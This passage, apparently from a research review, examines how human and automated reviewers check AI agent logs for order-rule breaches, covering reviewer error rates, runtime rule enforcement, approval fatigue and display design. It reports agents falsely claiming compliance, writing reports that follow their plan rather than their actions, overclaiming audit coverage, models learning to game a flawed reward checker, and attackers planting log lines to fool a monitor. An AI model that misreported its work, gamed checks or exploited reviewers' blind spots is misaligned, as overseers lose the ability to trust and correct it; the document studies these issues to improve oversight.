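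Ameur and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a partly simulated comparison of four agents. Correcting every agent's score with one shared pair of error rates never recovered the true ranking in 250 repetitions. Having people label a random sample of each agent's runs kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points for every agent. This method corrects an AI judge's mistakes but assumes the experts' labels are true, so if the experts overlook early triggers, it will reproduce their bias.

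Outcome bias would favour capable agents. If reviewers caught 60% of violations in successful runs and 80% in failed ones, and violations were equally common in both, they would catch 62% of violations by an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 70% by one that succeeds half the time. If both agents had the same violation rate, the more capable one would appear to break fewer rules simply because it finished more tasks.

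An investigator who misses an early event will probably blame a later one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs where a human had labelled the decisive step, the origin it found came before that step. The human labels could still be right, because the decisive step was defined as the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the model was used to find the earliest fault that led to the failure. The results do show that a finding can leave out much of a failure's history when it names only one step.

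In the running example, an investigator who missed the client file at step 14 might recommend blocking the file converter. Agents would still open client files through search previews, and the next transfer could go by email. If investigators made such mistakes at random, their reports would tend to blame many different causes, and a company that compared fifty incidents could still find the common one. If every investigator overlooked previews, though, all fifty reports would blame something else.

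Developers sometimes train a model by having a checker accept or reject its answers and making accepted answers more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how random errors by the checker affect this training. In their model, the outcome depends on Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the index is positive, errors only slow learning. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns the wrong behaviour. The invented reviewers have an index of 0.65, so random errors at their rates should only slow learning.

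Experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained to write code reached a peak score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones. When both error rates were 30%, the peak was still 0.869. But most of these figures come from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model that collapsed with 30% of its rewards flipped, although its index was still 0.4.

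Systematic errors can be much worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems using a checker that was perfect except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another.

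In log review, missing a violation corresponds to accepting a bad answer. If a company trained an agent on verdicts from reviewers who always overlook search previews, the agent might learn to open client files through previews. Nobody has tested this with human verdicts on order rules, and the agent would learn this only if it already used previews sometimes and gained from doing so. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) emphasises that real checkers make persistent errors on particular tasks, whereas most robustness studies assume random errors. Persistent errors don't always do harm. Gupta and Joshi list a study in which faulty code tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged.

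Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that sound fluent, developers treat the approvals as successes, and training produces agents whose plans are even easier to approve without reading. They infer the loop from known parts of the process and did not observe all of it in a deployed system.

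### Learning the rule from people's verdicts

People who can't write a temporal formula may still recognise an acceptable run, and several methods infer the rule from their verdicts. A wrong verdict can therefore change the rule that software applies to every later run.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, developed one such method. It works as follows:

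1. The program generates every formula up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with an initial set of labelled sequences.
2. It takes one of the simplest remaining formulas as its current guess and picks a rival.
3. It constructs a sequence that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and asks a person to label it.
4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer, then repeats the process with another rival.

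The method can work with few labels. In tests on 36 target formulas, including one of the form "never b after a", it found every target when it compared all rivals. It started from as many as 5.1 million candidates and, for sequences without restrictions, needed about 16 labels on average, including the ten initial ones. But a simulated teacher that never made mistakes gave all the labels, and Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

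Deleting every formula that is inconsistent with a reviewer's answer makes the method fast but leaves it with no protection against a wrong answer. Suppose the correct rule is "never send anything outside after opening a client file", and the program shows a reviewer a sequence in which the agent opens a file, does something else and then sends an email. If the reviewer mistakenly accepts it, the program deletes the correct rule. Later answers can't bring it back, because every remaining rule must still agree with the mistaken answer. The program might end up with a rule that forbids sending only in the same step as opening the file.

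A single wrong label therefore rules out the correct rule. Formulas as large as "never b after a" needed about 19 labels on average. If errors are independent, someone who is right 95% of the time would have only a 38% chance of getting all 19 right, and someone who is right 99% of the time would have an 83% chance. If three people who are each right 95% of the time labelled every sequence and the majority label was used, the chance would rise from 38% to about 87%. Most sequences in these tests were only a few steps long, so people would rarely overlook an event, but they could still misunderstand what the rule should require.

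Roy and Huang did test incorrect hints, a different kind of mistake from labelling errors. The program still found every target when it used a wrong hint only to decide which rival to try next, but its success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used the hint to exclude formulas. This suggests that a method that relies on fallible people should lower a formula's rank instead of deleting it.

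*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) had people teach a robot to set a table by demonstrating the task twice and judging three of the robot's attempts. The program assigned each candidate rule a probability. When a person's verdict contradicted a rule, the program made that rule much less probable but kept it as a candidate. All 27 participants included in the results taught the robot to complete its test runs without error, although the program rated the exact intended rule most probable for only 16 of them.

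Shah and colleagues also assumed that people's verdicts were perfect, so they did not test whether their method could recover from mistakes. In principle, several correct verdicts could outweigh one wrong one, but repeated errors in the same direction would still defeat the method. If reviewers regularly missed client files opened long before a transfer, the most probable rule would forbid sending soon after opening a client file but allow it later, because that rule would fit their verdicts very well.

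### When imperfect review is still useful

Imperfect review still has value. In the company's 10,000 runs, a flagged run is about twelve times as likely as an average one to contain a violation, and a passed run is about a third as likely. Review can also deter misconduct, provide a sample and teach people how violations happen, but each only under certain conditions.

Review deters repeated violations because the chance of catching at least one grows with each violating run. If the company reviews a random 10% of runs and catches 70% of the violations in them, a violating run has only a 7% chance of being caught, but over 50 such runs the chance of catching at least one is 97%. This should influence developers and operators who expect consequences, and it might influence an agent whose training or instructions take account of being caught. Deterrence fails if they can predict what reviewers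 overlook, because a violation that nobody recognises will not be caught however often it is repeated.

A sample is informative if the company chooses it at random and labels it more carefully than usual. Even then, finding rare violations takes a large sample. The 9,435 passed runs contain 30 violations, so a random 500 would contain 1.6 on average, with about a one-in-five chance of containing none. The company should also avoid checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, recalculated after every run, contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

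A company can learn a lot from review even when the verdicts are too unreliable to estimate how often agents break a rule. One confirmed case is enough to show that agents can open client files through search previews, and the company can then fix the tool. But someone has to check the flags to find the real violations. At ten minutes each, 565 flags would take about 94 hours, and most of that time would go to false alarms.

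Review that misses 30% of violations may be acceptable for catching a recurring fault that does little harm each time. It offers much less protection when one transfer could expose every client's data, because any later chance to catch the agent comes after the harm is done.

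## Splitting the judgement into smaller ones

Only part of checking a run against an order rule needs a person. Someone has to decide, for example, which steps opened a client file and which sent something outside. The steps in the log are already numbered, so a program can then compare their order. This way, people answer small questions about single steps instead of judging the whole run.

### Labelling events and computing the order

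For a rule of the form "never X after Y", the procedure has five stages:

1. Fix the definitions. Before anyone reads a log, the rule's author decides what counts as each event, including hard cases such as search previews and failed uploads.
2. Find candidates. A program lists every step that might be either event. It should list too many steps rather than too few, because nobody will look at the ones it leaves out.
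3. Label the candidates. A person answers one factual question about each step, such as "Did this step show the agent anything from a client file?", without knowing how the run ended.
4. Compute the verdict. The program finds the first Y and the last X, and reports a violation if the last X came later.
5. Recheck the labels that matter. The program changes each label in turn and recomputes the verdict. If the verdict would change, a second person labels that step again.

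*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) supports the first stage, reporting that clear rules and higher pay improved annotators' performance. It borrows a distinction from law between a rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, and a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", which leaves the person applying it to decide what is excessive. "Sending anything outside" is closer to a standard until someone lists what it covers.

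In the running example, suppose the program picks out six of the 120 steps.

| Step | What the log shows | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opens the office address list | Client file? | No |
| 9 | Emails a supplier | Sent outside? | Yes |
| 14 | Runs a search, and the preview opens a client file | Client file? | Yes |
| 38 | Opens a spreadsheet template | Client file? | No |
| 71 | Uploads a spreadsheet to an outside file converter | Sent outside? | Yes |
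| 104 | Saves a file to a shared drive | Sent outside? | No |

The first Y is step 14 and the last X is step 71, so the program reports a violation. Those are the only two steps where changing a single label could reverse the verdict, so the second person checks two steps instead of six. Nobody needs to settle whether the shared drive at step 104 counts as outside, because the run broke the rule either way.

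The recheck can also correct a mistake. If the first person had labelled step 14 "no", the program would have found no opening and passed the run. But changing the label to "yes" at any one of steps 3, 14 and 38 would have changed the verdict to a violation, so all three steps would go to the second person, who might recognise the preview.

The program can miss a pair of mistakes. If the first person had wrongly labelled both step 14 and step 71 "no", correcting only one of them would still leave the run compliant, so the program would send back neither label. It could also test pairs of labels, but it would then send back most of the list.

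### What the split gains and what it leaves

Under the three-link model, with a 90% chance of success at each link, using a program to compute the order of events raises detection from 0.73 to 0.81. Careful notes could achieve the same gain, but the program does so every time. It also removes false alarms caused by remembering two events in the wrong order. The remaining misses come from unlisted or mislabelled events.

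Rechecking helps only with wrong labels. Suppose the 90% for each event is the product of a 95% chance that the program lists it and a 95% chance that the person labels it correctly. The program will then list both events in about 90% of violating runs (0.95 × 0.95), so even perfect labelling could not raise detection above that.

Each extra label is also another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a compliant run opens a client file early and then makes 20 internal transfers. If a person wrongly labels 1% of such transfers as "sent outside", about 18% of these runs will look like violations. The recheck removes most of these false alarms, because a single wrong "yes" decides the verdict and is therefore rechecked. If the second person errs independently at the same rate, both people will mislabel the same step in only about 0.2% of these runs.

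### How well people and programs label events

People seem able to label actions quite consistently. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three annotators independently label 120 agent tools by what they do, such as sending, deleting or spending. Some tools were chosen because they were ambiguous. Agreement was high on the type of action (Krippendorff's α of 0.88), and on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone else (κ of 0.89). However, the annotators judged each tool from its description, and an individual call can be harder to classify. For example, a tool for running code may send data out in one call and not in the next.

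An AI classifier labelled the same tools less reliably. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that the ban covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring its least confident answers to a person cut the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The classifier had been confident in most of its misses.

Small mistakes in labelling events can noticeably change the results, even when the rules are checked correctly. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through programs that check temporal rules, such as a ban on deleting anything without earlier approval. Four of these programs, three of them existing tools, flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks. But the researchers used text patterns to recognise events, and one pattern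 for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Other patterns labelled read-only calls as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on a second set of attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

The remaining false alarms came mainly from information missing from the logs. That second set of logs recorded no approvals, so a rule against deleting without approval flagged every deletion, however carefully the logs were labelled. Attackers can also plant false evidence. In the same study, one planted line made a payment look legitimate to a simple check, which then missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack failed once the check required the payee to come from the lookup that was supposed to supply it.

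Finding the possible causes of a failure can be harder than judging them. *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a bachelor's thesis (Pachedzhiev, 2026), tested this with AI judges on 58 failed runs averaging about 52 steps. One method split each log into overlapping chunks of 25 steps, collected possible causes from each chunk, and narrowed them to at most five. The collected causes left out the decisive step in 26 of the 58 runs. In the other 32, the narrowing kept that step 26 times.

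The final judge in that experiment still saw the whole log, so it could in principle recover a step the search had missed. It found the decisive step in 17 runs with the search and 14 without it, but the search raised token use more than fourfold. *LongRCA Bench* also got better results from AI judges by extracting suspicious passages first. Causes of failure are harder to recognise than uploads or opened files, so a search for events should miss fewer items than a search for causes. But a company using the five-stage procedure should still have someone read a random sample of logs in full, because that is the only way to find out what the list leaves out.

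### Checking order rules automatically

If a program can recognise both events, it can check the rule while the agent is running and block the forbidden step. Kamath and colleagues built a system called AGENT-C that does this. Its rules use five basic forms:

- Forall and Exists place conditions on every call to a tool, or require at least one call.
- Before requires that an earlier call has already happened.
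- After requires that a later call will happen.
- Seq is true if one call is followed at some point by another.

The order rule is the negation of Seq:

not Seq(open_client_file, True, send_outside, True)

Each "True" is a condition on the call written before it, and here it means that any such call counts. A trajectory satisfies the rule only if no call to send_outside comes after a call to open_client_file. Seq requires the first call to be strictly earlier than the second, so a single script that opened a client file and then sent an email would not break this version of the rule.

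Conditions can make a rule much more specific. For the shop agent that disclosed an order to an unverified customer, the rule uses Before to require an earlier call that looked up the customer by email. It also checks that the lookup succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer.

AGENT-C applies the rules each time the agent's language model proposes a tool call:

1. It reads any facts the rules need from the tools, such as who owns an order.
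2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AGENT-C discards it and the model tries again, up to a limit.

The third step checks whether the run can still comply with the rule. An agent that opens a file it must later close can still comply by closing it, so the run may continue. But once a client file is open, no later action can make an outside transfer compliant, so AGENT-C stops the transfer before it happens.

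Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. The table shows the results for two commercial models from 2025.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy without AGENT-C | Followed the policy with AGENT-C | Also completed the task without AGENT-C | Also completed the task with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
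| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 23.5% of these tasks without AGENT-C, but again in 100% with it. With DynaGuard, an alternative in which an AI model reads the policy in English and judges each call, a smaller open model followed the policy in only 77.1% of the ordinary retail tasks. AGENT-C's main drawback was that it made the smaller model take 44% longer on ordinary tasks than it did with no safeguard.

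The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because the design guarantees that every call it lets through complies with the written rules. They don't show that the written rules capture everything the company meant. The rules have three further limits:

- They can refer to the results of earlier calls, but not to the result of the call being checked or of any later one.
- They can consult the state of a tool only through functions that the tool's developers provide.
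- They can't say "at the very next step".

AGENT-C also records tool calls, not conversation. Some policies required the customer's explicit confirmation, so the researchers added a tool whose only purpose was to record it. An agent that called this tool without the customer's consent would still satisfy the rule.

### Why step 71 still needs a judgement about meaning

In the running example, no step is likely to be called "open_client_file" or "send_outside". Step 14 is a call to a search tool, and the client file appears only in the result, so AGENT-C could not have detected it before the search ran. By step 71 AGENT-C could check the result, but only if someone had supplied a test that recognises a client file in a preview.

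Step 71 may be a call to a tool named "convert_file". Whether it sends anything outside the company depends on who runs the converter, and a judge can't tell that from the tool's name or the file format. The company could list the addresses it controls and treat every other destination as outside. This would classify most emails and uploads, but it wouldn't help if the log doesn't record where a script sends a file. If the rule covers only client data, someone also has to decide whether anything in the spreadsheet counts as client data.

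*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against what the agent has already done. Where code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, it asks an AI judge a narrow yes-or-no question, separate from the order of events, and shows the judge only the relevant values. *VIGIL* (2026) also uses rules about order and history, which it applies to a whole run.

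A person could answer the same kind of question. At step 71, the program would already have recorded that a client file was open, so the person would only need to judge whether the converter belongs to the company. That answer could still be wrong, but the error would be much easier to find and correct than a wrong impression of all 120 steps.

### Splitting by time

Dividing a long log into segments is simpler. Suppose three people read steps 1 to 40, 41 to 80 and 81 to 120. The first sees a client file but no transfer after it, the second sees a transfer but no client file, and the third sees neither. All three could correctly report that their own segment contains no violation, so the company would wrongly pass the run.

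The readers should therefore report events instead of verdicts. If each reader reports the first Y and the last X in their segment, a program can compare the earliest Y with the latest X overall and get the right answer for any number of segments. For a rule of the form "no X after Y until Z", the readers would also have to report when Z occurred.

Checkpoints divide the work by pausing the agent partway through so that a person can check its progress. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where to put them. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked whether the result looked right, then searched from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Frequent checks take time, but longer gaps between them leave more steps to search and redo when something goes wrong.

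Their model weighs these costs. For each possible next checkpoint, the expected time is:

time to confirm + the sum, over each step m since the last check, of P(first error at m) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the steps from m) + expected time for the rest of the task

The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the least burdensome next checkpoint from each position. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. After the first step, the program places checks at steps 2, 3 and 5, so the agent runs longer without supervision once the riskier steps are over.

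Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, sometimes with the model's checkpoints and sometimes with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds. With checkpoints, tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, about the same time when it came in the middle and 4.5% more time when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred checkpoints.

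The experiment measured time and preference, not how accurately people applied a rule. The model also rests on the assumption that once a person approves a step, all the earlier ones are correct. That is reasonable for an error like a wrong item in a shopping cart but misleading for a rule about order. Opening the client file at step 14 was not an error, so a person checking at step 40 would rightly approve everything so far. The next checkpoint has to show that a client file is now open, because the upload at step 71 will look permissible if the person sees only the steps since the last approval.

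### Splitting by rule

A company with five order rules could have reviewers read the log five times, checking one rule each time. They would then look for two kinds of event per reading instead of ten, which should reduce the errors people make when they search for several targets at once. But at ten minutes a reading, each run would take 50 minutes to review, and a tired reviewer may skim the later readings.

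Labelling events avoids most of the repetition. If several rules concern outside transfers, a person can label each transfer once and the program can apply every rule to those labels. A simple label is enough only if the rules define a transfer in the same way. If one rule counts a failed upload as a transfer and another doesn't, the label also has to record whether the upload failed.

### Approving one action at a time

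Many agents ask for permission before they act, which splits the judgement into one decision per action. To apply an order rule, the person must know what has already happened. Suppose two runs reach the same upload at step 71, but only one opened a client file earlier. If the prompt is only "Upload this spreadsheet to a file converter?", it is identical in both runs, although the correct answers differ.

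Someone who relies on that prompt alone can do no better than chance. If they refuse 30% of such uploads, they will stop 30% of the forbidden ones and 30% of the permitted ones. Their sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 whatever share they refuse. To do better, they would have to remember approving the search at step 14, one prompt among dozens, and know that its result contained a client file. Adding the line "The agent opened a client file at step 14" to the prompt would remove the problem.

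People also approve many actions that nobody asked for. In the main part of the permission experiment, Yan analysed results from 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what those tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

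One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven overreaching actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Participants | Overreaching actions approved when shown in a prompt |
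|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| AI reviewer refers some actions to the person | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Person's own rules decide, or send the action back to them | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Setting rules in advance did not improve protection. Including automatic decisions, the third group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything. This was mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

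The approval rates in the table come from an exploratory analysis. The third group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the comparison does not prove that writing rules made people more willing to approve. Recruitment was not fully random, because Yan added participants to the third group later, but the difference in blocking was similar without them. The experiment did not involve order rules or real consequences. Its prompts stated the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved at least 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

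Treating such approvals as evidence of what people want would be risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' requests for permission. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a system turned ten quick approvals into a permanent "allow", the rule could reflect a habit the person formed while tired.

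### Whether small judgements invite recency

A person who labels one step at a time has no overall belief to update, unlike participants in the step-by-step format in which Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect. The program also gives the same verdict whatever order the labels arrive in.

The order could still affect individual labels. Someone who has just labelled ten harmless transfers may look less carefully at the eleventh, or may hesitate to be strict at the start of a batch. Showing the candidates to each person in a different random order would keep these effects from always falling on the same steps. Some steps make no sense on their own, though. If a log entry is only "upload file 3", the person needs to see where file 3 came from, so the program has to include that earlier step with the question.

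### Missing comparisons with people

No published experiment appears to have had people judge the same agent logs both as a whole and in parts, so the expected gain rests on the arithmetic and on studies of the separate pieces. The closest human example is a small pilot in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a study of how AI agents use material their subordinates prepared. Its readers had disagreed about where one label ended and the next began, so the researchers replaced each label with factual questions and derived the label from the answers. One question about a court ruling was whether it answered the disputed point using the record or a lawyer's version of the record.

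New annotators tried the questions on a small sample. They disagreed on four of the 10 rulings and three of the 12 witness items that received final labels, and a third reader settled the disagreements. So factual questions don't guarantee agreement, and the pilot can't show whether they improved it, because nobody labelled the same items with and without them.

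## Displays, summaries and reviewer training

A company whose reviewers judge whole runs can still change what it shows them and how it trains them. Most studies of such changes measure whether people can tell that an agent's answer is wrong, not whether they can tell that the agent broke a rule while reaching it. Better displays usually save time, but whether they help people catch more errors seems to depend on the task.

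### Three studies of one interface

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface lists the agent's plan and every action, summarises each group of actions and links actions to screenshots.

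In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once while they supervised. They could edit its plan or take over the browser. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got these results:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
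| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common fault was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. Several people looked mainly at the final result, or opened the log only when the result seemed odd. Reviewers who work this way would miss the breach in the running example, where the result looks fine.

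The second study compared three hand-made displays of finished runs. Eight of its participants had also taken part in the first. Each display came with three tasks, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| Display | What it emphasised | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The sequence of actions | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
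| Citations | A short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | Requirements met or unmet, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The wrong answers were 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so people may have done best with the checklist partly because its tasks were easier. They also spent the most time with the checklist and went back to the full log most often when using it.

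Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study was a better test. They added the checklist, highlights and a short account of the run to the ordinary log, and linked them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

They reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. For example, catching a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and g was −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

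| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

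The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that they wrongly rejected two of 24 right answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, a sensitivity of 54%.

Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, much as programmers were often confident about code that still contained a defect. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised participants' confidence. They made the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met also got check marks. The intervals are wide, and many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

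In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with 14 people recruited from a university. Their tool picks out the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer, highlights the relevant parts and lets the user work with the pages directly. The average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Overall accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and accuracy when the agent was wrong rose from 61% to 68%. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

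A tool that selects evidence for the agent's answer could hide a breach of an order rule. When the researchers labelled 96 runs by hand, they counted only 25% of the steps as such evidence, leaving out steps such as failed attempts and routine navigation. If the search at step 14 contributed nothing to the finished spreadsheet, the tool would probably leave it out. To help reviewers check an order rule, the tool would have to select the steps that show whether the agent followed it.

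### Why a sensible sequence can mislead

Participants in the display studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Participants had the lowest success rate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which showed the sequence of steps most prominently.

This is a particular problem for order rules, because they may forbid a sensible way to do office work. Looking something up in a client file and then sending out a document is a natural sequence, so a reviewer who asks "would I have done it this way?" may well answer yes and pass the run. It is better to ask whether anything left the company after the agent opened the first client file.

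Displays can also obscure the order of events. One participant said that an early error made everything after it suspect, but that the citation display was "especially hard to validate if it reverses the order of steps". Written accounts often give the result before explaining where it came from. In the running example, an account might mention the converted spreadsheet before the earlier search, and a hurried reader could think the upload came first. Putting step numbers beside each fact and keeping the account in chronological order would avoid this.

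Participants also struggled when a display left out too much of the sequence. Some found the checklist disconnected from the run and had to reconstruct what had happened. A reviewer applying an order rule needs the sequence even more, so the two relevant events should probably appear in a short chronological list with links to the full log.

Participants also found it hard to check for missing information. One said they could confirm particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Reviewers have to make that second kind of check to pass a run under an order rule. A reviewer who relied on a green check mark beside "nothing sent after opening a client file" would be trusting that the software had recognised every opening and every transfer.

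### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many users read only the message that an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with logs from real coding sessions. In the 5,115 sessions that had both, agents mentioned an average of 9.4% of their actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims.

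The researchers also gave an AI model each report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied. Its lists included about a fifth of what was in the logs. Reports have to leave some things out, since one that covered every action would be as long as the log. But they left out a similar amount whether or not the agent had kept to its plan, so a short report doesn't show that a run went smoothly.

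The study also measured whether agents described what they had done or what they had planned to do. It reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading and writing, and calculated:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other actions come between them. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative score means it is closer to the log.

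Suppose an agent plans to upload a spreadsheet, read a client file and write a letter, but reads the file before the upload. If it reports the three actions in their planned order, all three match the order of the plan, but at most two match the order of the log. The score is (3 − 2) / 3, or about 0.33. The log shows that the agent broke the rule "never send anything outside after opening a client file", but the report describes a compliant run.

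Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so agents' reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims, and it doesn't show how often agents reversed two particular events. Still, the correlation gives reviewers a reason not to rely on an agent's report for the order of events.

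Agents that break rules may also describe the breach as acceptable. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined final reports after rule violations. For the six models that broke rules most often, it covered 119 runs:

| What the agent wrote about the violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely reported that it had complied | 49 |
| Described the action but didn't call it a violation | 44 |
| Disclosed the violation, with or without a justification | 24 |
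| Left it out | 2 |

Models differed widely, and two others never falsely reported compliance. The 44 reports that described the action are useful to a reviewer who knows the rule, but not to one who only looks for an admission.

### How a summary could lose step 14

An agent could summarise the running example like this: "Emailed the supplier, filled in the spreadsheet, converted it to the requested format and saved it to the shared drive." Every claim is true, but the summary describes the upload at step 71 as a conversion and omits the client file at step 14.

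If the agent mentioned 11 of its 120 steps, roughly the average share in the coding sessions, and chose them at random, the chance of including both step 14 and step 71 would be less than 1%. Real summaries tend to cover the steps that produced the result, so they are more likely than a random selection to include the conversion and less likely to include the search.

If a second AI agent wrote the summary, the first agent would not influence it, but the summary could still leave things out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which an agent opened 75 of 100 files. Its report listed what it had covered and did not mention the other 25. A summarizing agent could similarly skip part of a log and report that it had found no violation.

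A summary written to check the rule would be safer. It would list every step that might have opened a client file or sent something outside, with its number and a link, and state which parts of the log the summariser had read. The company could test such summaries by adapting the method of *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares what can be recovered from an agent's reports and from its execution record. One group of reviewers would use the summary to answer "did the agent open a client file, and at which step?", and another would use the log.

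### Linking findings to evidence

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap between what an agent reports and what it does. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether AI monitors can find decisions that a user should check, and whether they can point to the evidence. One of its three parts uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user gave feedback on one of the agent's decisions. The monitor has to identify that decision from the log up to the cutoff.

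Their method for helping the monitor works in four steps:

1. A program divides the log into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and its original text.
2. It combines related pieces into behaviours, each made up of a request, the agent's actions and its response.
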